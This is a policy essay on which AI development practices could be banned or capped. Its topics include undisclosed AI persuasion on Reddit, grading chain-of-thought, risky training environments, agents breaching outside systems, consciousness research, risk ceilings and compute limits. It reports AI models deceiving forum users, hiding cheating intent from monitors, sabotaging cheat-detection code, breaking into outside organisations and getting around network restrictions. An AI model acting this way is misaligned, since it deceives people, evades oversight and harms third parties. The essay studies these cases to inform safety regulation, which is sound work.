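Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling anyone. In some of these, the AI posed as a rape survivor or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, a second model first guessed the target's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

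People who know they are in a study may argue differently, and the researchers, who wanted realism, maintained that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. They dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, so the figure never went through peer review.

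On O'Neill's reading of Kant, the study was clearly wrong because its design depended on deceiving its participants. The information could also have been gathered without deception. OpenAI, for example, has tested its models on posts from the same forum by having them write replies in private and paying people to compare those replies with human ones. This is less realistic, since the raters aren't defending their own views. A more realistic version could recruit volunteers who agree beforehand that they may sometimes be arguing with machines.

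Existing rules were weak. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but this advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. In the United States, the main federal rule on consent in research covers studies that the government funds or conducts, so it may not apply to a company that experiments on its own users.

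According to the draft paper, no forum user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The moderators learned of the study because the researchers told them after it ended. A less candid team might never have been caught, so a ban would need the website to help check accounts and developers to be required to register experiments on the public before starting them.

### Training a model on its written reasoning

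Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. When a developer finds a plan to cheat in that reasoning, the obvious remedy is to penalise the model for it in training. The reasoning then contains fewer such plans, and at first the model also behaves better.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model at OpenAI that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that read the first model's reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Light pressure helped, but under heavier pressure much of the cheating continued and the model stopped writing down that it meant to cheat.

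Written reasoning is an imperfect record even without such a penalty. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into test questions and found that one Claude model mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. The record is still worth protecting, because a monitor that catches some cheating is better than one that a developer has trained its model to get past, and a developer can't easily tell when its training has had that effect.

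OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders, the programs that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, do not see the model's written reasoning. A rule requiring this would be specific enough to verify. An inspector could read the code that passes material to the grader and check the logs, and two inspectors should agree on the result. Without access to the code and logs, a breach would be very hard to detect, because a model that has learned to hide its plans and a model with nothing to hide both produce reasoning that looks harmless.

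The rule also has gaps. A developer could grade a summary of the reasoning instead, which applies much the same pressure. Graders that see only the final answer may also shape the reasoning indirectly, because a model tends to use the same style in its reasoning and its answer. And if developers switch to models that reason in numbers rather than words, they could follow the rule and still lose the ability to read the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls that ability fragile partly for this reason. A strict ban would need an exception for experiments like that of Baker and colleagues, which had to break the rule to show why it matters.

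### Training environments judged too risky to run

In reinforcement learning, a model practises inside an environment, which might be a folder of broken software to repair or a simulated company network to attack. Models learn more useful skills in realistic environments. But a model can do damage during training if its environment is connected to live systems, and a model that finds a flaw in the scoring may learn habits that last after training.

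In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in programming environments where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this other misbehavior, even though the model cheated as much as before. An outsider comparing the harmful run with the much safer one would see the same tasks and the same cheating, and only the instructions would differ.

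On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Training a model to act on computer systems carries much the same danger as such a test, and may repeat the task many thousands of times while rewarding whatever succeeds.

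No law names environments that developers may not run, and developers decide for themselves which of their environments to label "higher-risk". Others could check a rule that listed specific features. An environment might count as high-risk if it had any connection to outside networks, rewarded the model for breaking into systems or avoiding detection, or let the model alter its own score. The developer could then run it only after an outside team had tried and failed to escape it or cheat its scoring. The rule would still allow these environments because the same exercises can teach a model to find and repair weaknesses. The outside test would catch a missing safeguard more reliably than a subtle flaw in the scoring, which developers themselves often discover only when a model exploits it.

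### Tests that can reach real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

These were real versions of the hospital attack, except that neither company had chosen its victims. A ban on deliberately testing models on outsiders without their consent would therefore have limited use, since it would not have forbidden anything the companies meant to do. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has the same gap. It punishes people who intentionally enter computers without permission, so a company whose agent escapes a badly built test can say it didn't intend the intrusion. A better rule would hold the developer responsible for any contact with an outside system, intended or not.

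Developers have reason to leave tests partly open to real systems, because sealed copies are expensive to build and lack the clutter of real networks. A model that recognises an imitation may also behave differently in it. But the owners of the real systems bear the risk. A developer that needs realism can pay an organisation for permission to test on its network. Companies already give such permission to people they hire to look for weaknesses in their defences.

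The containment rules that followed were mostly orders to stop work. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests. OpenAI stopped internal work on its then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra model wherever that work didn't meet tightened controls. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

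Confidence is a weak standard for restarting, because the developer alone decides when it has enough. A permanent rule could instead require:

- no working connection from the test to any outside network, which an independent team confirms by trying to find one
- written permission from the owner of any real system that the model may contact
- an automatic stop, outside the model's control, if any traffic leaves the test
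- prompt notice to anyone the model has reached

The last two matter because developers haven't reliably noticed escapes on their own. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The breaches Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April. A victim can report a break-in without knowing who did it, so an inspector would need to match such reports against developers' test logs.

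### Systems that might be conscious

All the methods so far can hurt people, and some may also hurt the AI. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) see little reason to think that existing systems are conscious, meaning that there is something it feels like to be them. But they argue that developers might build conscious ones soon, perhaps by accident, and that systems able to suffer would matter morally for their own sake. Since software is easy to copy, a mistake could affect a very large number of these systems. Other researchers think that consciousness requires a living body, in which case no program on ordinary computers could be conscious, but nobody can confidently show that this is true.

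The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on research into AI consciousness, because its results could help careless people build systems that suffer. Butlin and Lappas reply that the same research could teach developers how to avoid building such systems, and that a moratorium wouldn't prevent accidents. They cite Perceiver, a model whose designers unintentionally reproduced parts of a structure that one leading theory associates with consciousness. This is a good argument against banning study of the subject, but a weaker one against banning the deliberate building of conscious systems, since people can study the systems they already have. But Butlin and Lappas think much progress will probably require experiments with new systems. Lappas works for Conscium, a London company in this field, so he has an interest in the answer.

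Their own proposal comes close to a ban on building such systems for profit. An organisation should try to develop a conscious system only if two conditions hold:

- the work will contribute significantly to preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI, or to understanding the benefits and risks of AI consciousness
- effective mechanisms are in place to minimise the risk that the system suffers or causes suffering

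An organisation experimenting with AI that might be conscious could run fewer copies for less time, deny the public access and add only the abilities the experiment needs. It should move in small steps towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, assess each one before starting the next, and consult outside experts on whether to go on. It should withhold technical details that would let careless people copy the system. If it comes to believe that it has accidentally built a conscious system, it should generally pause and not deploy it. Butlin and Lappas think large-scale deployment of systems that are probably conscious is very unlikely to be justified.

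These principles are voluntary commitments. The words "significantly" and "effective" leave a lot to the organisation's judgement, so two inspectors could easily disagree. An inspector could count copies and confirm that the organisation had consulted outside experts, but couldn't establish whether the system was conscious, because no accepted test exists. Researchers can at most check a system for features that are important in theories of consciousness.

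Training a chatbot to insist that it could not possibly be conscious is a narrower practice and would be easier to rule out. Butlin and Lappas object to it because many experts think AI consciousness is possible. Training a model either to deny or to claim consciousness also spoils whatever evidence its own statements might offer, much as penalising written reasoning does. An inspector could look for either kind of training in the developer's training examples and grading instructions.

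### Which methods can be banned outright?

The acceptable and unacceptable versions of nearly all these methods look alike from outside the company. The methods differ in how easily someone with inside access could tell the two versions apart.

| Method | What makes it unacceptable | What an inspector would check | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pirated books | The developer had no lawful copy | Purchase and licence records | Ban |
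| Experiments on the public | The participants did not agree | Consent records and account logs | Ban |
| Labelling disturbing material | Low pay, long exposure, poor support | Subcontractors' payslips and shift records | Minimum terms |
| Grading written reasoning | The grader sees the reasoning | Training code and logs | Ban, except in approved research |
| High-risk training environments | Weak isolation or flawed scoring | The environment, by trying to break it | Condition |
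| Tests of hacking ability | The model can reach systems whose owners have not agreed | Written permissions and network traffic | Ban on contact without permission; condition on isolation |
| Building possibly conscious systems | The system may suffer, for little benefit | The research plan and number of copies | Condition |

An outright ban works best when records can show whether a developer broke it, such as whether it bought a book or gave a model's reasoning to the grader. Training environments are harder to judge because their safety depends on how well people built them, and the evidence for it is that someone tried to break them and failed. Banning every environment that might be dangerous would also stop work that teaches models to defend computer systems. A ban on recursive self-improvement would face the same difficulty, since much of that work looks like ordinary programming.

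The bans in the table would leave developers with a lawful way to get most of what they want, so complying would mainly take more money and time. That can still tempt a company racing its rivals to break the bans, and conscience may not be enough to stop it. Chappidi and Singh (2026) found in *To Build or Not to Build?* that organisations often abandon AI projects, or decline to start them, for reasons that have little to do with ethics, including cost, technical trouble and legal risk. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. By Alsup's account, the company grew less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept the files.

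## How much risk of catastrophe is too much?

A developer that follows every rule on methods may still build a model that helps someone start an epidemic, so limits on AI also need to include a maximum level of risk. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants have set numerical limits on risk for decades.

### Ceilings in other industries

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which its inspectors still use. It divides risks into three regions. A risk is unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. Below one in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually ask for further reductions. Between these limits, people tolerate the risk for the sake of benefits such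 as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE calls these figures guidelines, and in most industries the risk is far lower. Even in construction, about one worker in 21,000 died in the year to 2000. But the upper limit normally applies whatever the benefits, because HSE bases it on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some protection. HSE weighs costs against benefits mainly for risks below the limit, partly because that weighing alone would put no upper bound on risk. Jones's model illustrates this problem, since a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable under it in one case.

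The duty to keep reducing a risk is separate from the ceiling. According to HSE, the key case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. In practice, an operator must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for chemical sites and has since been withdrawn, values each death avoided at about £1.65 million and mentions a suggested upper limit on cost of ten times the benefit. On those figures, a safeguard expected to save two lives is worth about £3.3 million, and the operator of a very dangerous plant might have to spend about £33 million on it.

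Aviation has a risk limit for each possible failure on an aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. The probability of each such failure should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. At one in a billion, if 1,000 planes of one type each fly for 100,000 hours, a particular failure has about a 10% chance of ever bringing one down.

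Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each possible failure comes from accident records. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faulty aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and that the new target was fewer than one. Dividing that target among an assumed 100 possible failures gives the limit for each.

American nuclear guidelines limit how often events that come before any deaths may happen. To judge changes to existing plants, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed limits of one in 10,000 per reactor each year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material (NRC 1997). The NRC treats its safety goals as general guidance and doesn't use them to decide individual licences. Experience provides a rough check on the first figure. The world's power reactors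 have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have wholly or partly melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one for every 4,000 reactor-years, although four of the five were outside the United States.

| Where the figure applies | What it limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| UK workplaces | A worker's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| UK workplaces | A member of the public's chance of dying | 1 in 10,000 a year |
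| UK major industrial sites | An accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US aircraft | Each catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US nuclear reactors | A large early release | 1 in 100,000 a year |

### Applying the figures to extinction

If AI carried a 1% chance of human extinction each year, it would expose everyone to a risk 100 times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. At that rate, the chance of extinction would be about 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and just under 40% over 50 years.

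Five developers that each imposed a separate 1% annual risk would reach that 40% in ten years. A ceiling therefore has to cover the whole industry, or the regulator has to divide it among the companies. American regulators of rocket launches have used both separate and combined limits for different hazards. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and now allow 100 in a million for all three together.

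This calculation assumes that each year adds the same amount of risk. If most of the risk comes from one event, such as the first time a company builds a superintelligence, a yearly figure is misleading and the ceiling should apply to that event.

HSE considers a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death broadly acceptable. If each of eight billion people faced that risk, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. If they died in separate accidents, the actual toll would be close to 8,000 almost every year. A system with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion at once has the same expected toll, but in almost every year it would kill nobody.

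A ceiling designed for separate accidents doesn't transfer simply to extinction, partly because regulators can learn less from experience. If separate accidents were killing 8,000 people a year, a regulator would soon notice if that number doubled, and could act. Extinction provides no such series of deaths to count, and nobody would be left to tighten the ceiling afterwards. Fifty years without extinction would be almost certain if the yearly risk were one in a million, but would still be 60% likely if it were 1%.

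A limit on each person's risk also doesn't account for how many people could die at once. Under a separate HSE guideline, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE's withdrawn advice on chemical sites extends this to other death tolls, halving the permitted frequency each time the toll doubles. The limit is one in 500,000 a year for 5,000 deaths, and would be one in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths.

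HSE's limit on individual risk would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, 80 million times the 1 in 800 billion implied by its guideline for large accidents. HSE warns that this guideline may not suit very different kinds of risk, so 1 in 800 billion isn't a serious proposal for AI. But 1 in 10,000 is the most lenient figure anyone could borrow from HSE for a risk to the public, and it would add up to a 1% chance of extinction per century. HSE also accepts that society may refuse a hazard outright because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood".

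The duty to keep reducing risk could require more of developers than the ceiling does. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. At £1.65 million per life, that benefit is worth about £13 billion. If developers had to spend up to ten times a safeguard's benefit, this one could cost them about £130 billion. HSE never meant its method for sums like these, but they are a reason to doubt any developer that calls a useful safeguard too expensive.

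### From a risk threshold to a test of the model

A developer can't measure the chance of extinction in a laboratory, so it needs some way to turn a limit on that risk into something it can test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, and use them to help set capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do before extra safeguards become necessary. Companies would then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

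An example with invented numbers shows how a limit on risk can be converted into a limit on a test result. A regulator rules that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. The developer estimates that 20 groups a year will ask the model for help and that one request in 100 will get past its safeguards, so the model will help an average of 0.2 groups a year. To stay within the limit, the model may raise a group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 2,000 (0.2 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000). The developer then looks for a test result that corresponds to this increase, such as how often novices complete the hardest laboratory steps with the model's help. If novices do better than that with a new model, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before going ahead. Safeguards that stopped all but one request in 10,000 would keep the risk within the limit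 even if the model raised a group's chance of success to 5%.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from the risk. A regulator can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds that companies set by intuition may allow far more danger in one field than in the other. Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance also keeps a company from measuring a risk and then deciding that it is acceptable. The company also remains free to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

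Koessler and colleagues nonetheless want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because tests of a model's abilities are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will do. In the example above, the developer can measure how novices perform, but the figure of 20 groups is a guess, and a guess of 200 would make the limit ten times stricter. A company could also skew the guess to get the answer it wants. They suggest using outside assessors, and having a different one estimate each stage of an attack so that nobody can adjust the total.

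The threshold also needs a baseline. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the risk a new model adds. But if the baseline includes rivals' equally dangerous models, each company can claim that its own adds almost no risk, and all of them can behave recklessly because the others do. A regulator can prevent this by measuring every model against a world without any such models.

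Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level of risk, since doing so involves putting a value on lives and on future generations. Other industries offer limited guidance. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

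### Rules without a number

European and Californian rules on frontier AI require companies to deal with catastrophic risk but don't say how much is acceptable. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

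The developer must also justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests and later improvements to the model. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. The tiers may include probability estimates, but they don't have to. The Code therefore requires capability thresholds like those in the last step of Koessler's procedure, but makes the risk threshold behind them optional. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, and the EU's AI Office can challenge that definition.

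Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

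SB 53 uses almost the same number of victims as HSE's guideline for industrial sites, but the guideline also includes a frequency, one in 5,000 a year, and SB 53 doesn't. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one in ten or one in 10,000. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. A company that openly tolerated a 5% yearly chance of such an incident would apparently comply if it followed its framework. The definition is still useful because it settles which incidents count, and a legislature could add a probability later.

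### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The main reason for leaving the number out is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. Koessler and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers don't fully understand why their systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

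In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year for the specialists and 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters. A regulator that adopted HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would find the risk too high if it used the specialists' estimate but within the limit if it used the superforecasters'.

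In 2025, the institute asked experts a narrower question about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Without those safeguards, the increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Spread across eight billion people, that could add as little as one in seven million to each person's yearly risk of death, which is well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. But HSE's guideline for large accidents, extended in the same way as before, would allow an event of this size only once in 10 million years. A ceiling for AI therefore needs a limit based on the size of disasters as well as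 one on the risk to each person.

Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level on the virology test until after 2030, but when the researchers checked, a model already had. The forecast was embarrassingly wrong, but the error affects the date more than the 1.5%, because that figure assumed AI had reached the level. Asking conditional questions, and splitting a large question into parts that specialists know something about, makes expert judgement less fragile, but it doesn't settle which group is right about extinction.

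A rough estimate may still be enough for a decision. If a developer puts the yearly risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the whole range is above a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so the exact figure doesn't matter. The decision is harder when the range crosses the ceiling. If two equally credible experts estimate the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200, which comes almost entirely from the higher estimate. Averaging is the right way to calculate an expected loss, but it gives whoever chooses the experts great influence over the result.

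Another reply is that the developer should have to prove that the risk is low, as aircraft manufacturers do. Experience alone can't prove this, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Aircraft manufacturers can't test a new plane for a billion hours either, so they argue from its design. The FAA requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and it won't accept a low calculated probability as sufficient reason to dismiss a failure that experience suggests can happen. Manufacturers then calculate how likely several parts are to fail together.

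That calculation usually depends on the parts failing independently, which the FAA expects manufacturers to check. This assumption is harder to defend for AI, because two AI systems that learned from similar data may well share a weakness. Suppose a model answers 1% of dangerous requests despite being trained to refuse them, and a separate monitor misses 1% of dangerous answers. Together they let through one dangerous request in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one in 100 if the same trick defeats both.

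A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban, at least for now. People who give great weight to the deaths AI might prevent will object. But the developer should bear the burden because it holds most of the evidence and makes the profit, and regulators can adjust how much proof they require. For example, the NRC requires a better risk analysis from a nuclear operator the more the operator's case depends on it.

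For now, the most practical approach is to limit things that people can count, as the nuclear guidelines do with core damage. A regulator could limit how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, how often monitoring misses planted sabotage, or how often a model contacts outside systems without permission. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have violated the last of these limits, regardless of anyone's views on extinction risk. But AI lacks a known link between these events and a catastrophe. The two nuclear guidelines differ by a factor of ten, which fits the idea that most core damage shouldn't lead to a large early release. Nobody knows how many escapes by an AI system would precede a catastrophe, and the number may fall as systems become more capable, so a limit on escapes that is strict enough for today's models could be far too loose for later ones.

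## How much computing power, energy and public burden may AI development use?

Computing power and electricity are easier to measure than escapes or acts of sabotage. People want to limit AI developers' use of them for two reasons, and a limit that serves one may do nothing for the other. First, the computing power used to train a model roughly indicates how dangerous it could be. Second, data centres use electricity, water and land that other people need, and some pollute the air nearby.

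### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP and argued that models trained with much more would have new abilities that are hard to predict. A rule can therefore take effect above a set number of FLOP, though this is a crude trigger.

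The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model passes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, but it may keep training and selling the model either way. Applying the threshold to a harmless model therefore adds some testing and paperwork, whereas prohibiting the model would keep everyone from using it.

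*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs. Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the treaty's authorities. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be prohibited, though people could go on using existing models.

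This ban begins at a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. It would prohibit new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), which anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

Aguirre's own cap is a thousand times higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his later essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets it at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computing that goes into a model's output. He adds a cap on running speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, because a model that runs fast enough can do months of human work in hours, even if it took little computing to train. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ operations a second. The speed cap is generous, since Aguirre estimated in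 2023 that a system like GPT-4 needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person. The cap would let it run at least 10,000 times as fast.

The two proposals differ so much mainly because they aim to prevent different things. Aguirre's caps are a backstop against superintelligence. He accepts that systems below the caps could still do serious damage, and would use strict legal liability and licensing to deal with them. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress well before superintelligence. Aguirre's training cap may be out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the largest runs since then may have passed 10²⁷.

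### How many chips a cap allows

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At this speed, one chip would take about 29,000 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a thousand chips would reach the treaty's ban threshold in about 29 days. DeepSeek's published figures offer a rough check. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours of training for V3, the model it turned into R1. That is about 116,000 chip-days, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations at the same speed, which matches the figure Scher and colleagues give for R1.

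| Training threshold | What happens above it | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Prohibition | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act, Aguirre) | Reporting | 290 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) | Prohibition | 79 years |

At a rental price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.7 million, so the ban would affect universities and start-ups as well as frontier developers. The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² operations in 18 days, but they would need almost five years for 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore keep its own machines without being able to do much harm in secret. It is less clear whether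 rival states could check each other's larger facilities.

Inspectors also need to agree on what to count. Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary tenfold or more with the precision of the arithmetic, and suggests counting in 16-bit operations. He adds that training takes considerably less computing if a developer starts from an existing model or uses it to teach the new one. A rule that counted only the final run would let a company split one forbidden run into several permitted ones. Aguirre's cap avoids this by counting all the computing that went into the output.

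### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap on computing power gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. If that rate continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would perform as well as one of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Across the confidence interval, the equivalent today would range from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 28 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

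The treaty's lower threshold has the same problem. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then in about four and a half years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Given the interval for the halving time, this could take anywhere from about three years to nearly eight.

Later work suggests that a cap on computing might itself slow the efficiency gains that erode it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most past gains to a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that switch grew with the amount of computing used, and progress for small models was much slower than people had assumed. If future advances follow the same pattern, developers under a low cap will gain less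 from them. But both estimates measure how well models predict text and leave out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, so recent progress could well erode a cap faster than they imply.

The first of Scher and colleagues' two remedies is to let the treaty's authorities change the thresholds. To offset two years of progress at the central rate, the authorities would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and each cut would bring more small laboratories under the ban. Aguirre also expects that lower caps may become necessary, and he acknowledges that computing power might eventually become irrelevant, which would leave only direct limits on capability or risk.

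The second remedy, restricting research into better algorithms, is the most intrusive part of the proposal and the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can find a thousand chips from sales records or electricity use, but a researcher can work out a better training method with very little equipment. The treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other things, to catch such work. It would also have to separate research that leads towards superintelligence from research that makes ordinary software cheaper, and the same discovery often does both. Without these restrictions, though, a cap on computing power would mostly just delay superintelligence.

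### Who pays for a data centre

Electricity use is the largest burden that AI development places on other people. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and might use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, holds a yearly auction in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply, and customers pay the cost through their bills. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2024 auction's $14.7 billion total to existing and expected data centres.

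A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024. A new customer helps pay for existing wires if the grid has spare capacity. Otherwise, someone has to pay for new wires and power stations, so a rule about who pays matters most where the grid is nearly full.

The case for limiting water use is weaker at national level. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons of water directly for cooling in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public water systems take in. But a large site can strain supplies in a dry county, and land use is also a local matter. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans a data centre on about 444 acres near Brownsville, Texas, according to Jagran's Hindi report *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*.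 Capping the national total is therefore the wrong approach for both water and land, because a county needs to know how much a site will take from a particular river or neighbourhood.

### Building first in Memphis

The clearest case of a developer building first and getting permission later involves air pollution. xAI trains and runs its chatbot, Grok, at data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines at the first of these centres for months without pollution controls. In July 2025, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

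The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed. On 15 December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 (Tri-State Defender) to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. According to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025), xAI had pointed to data that showed no high levels of pollution in or near the surrounding communities.

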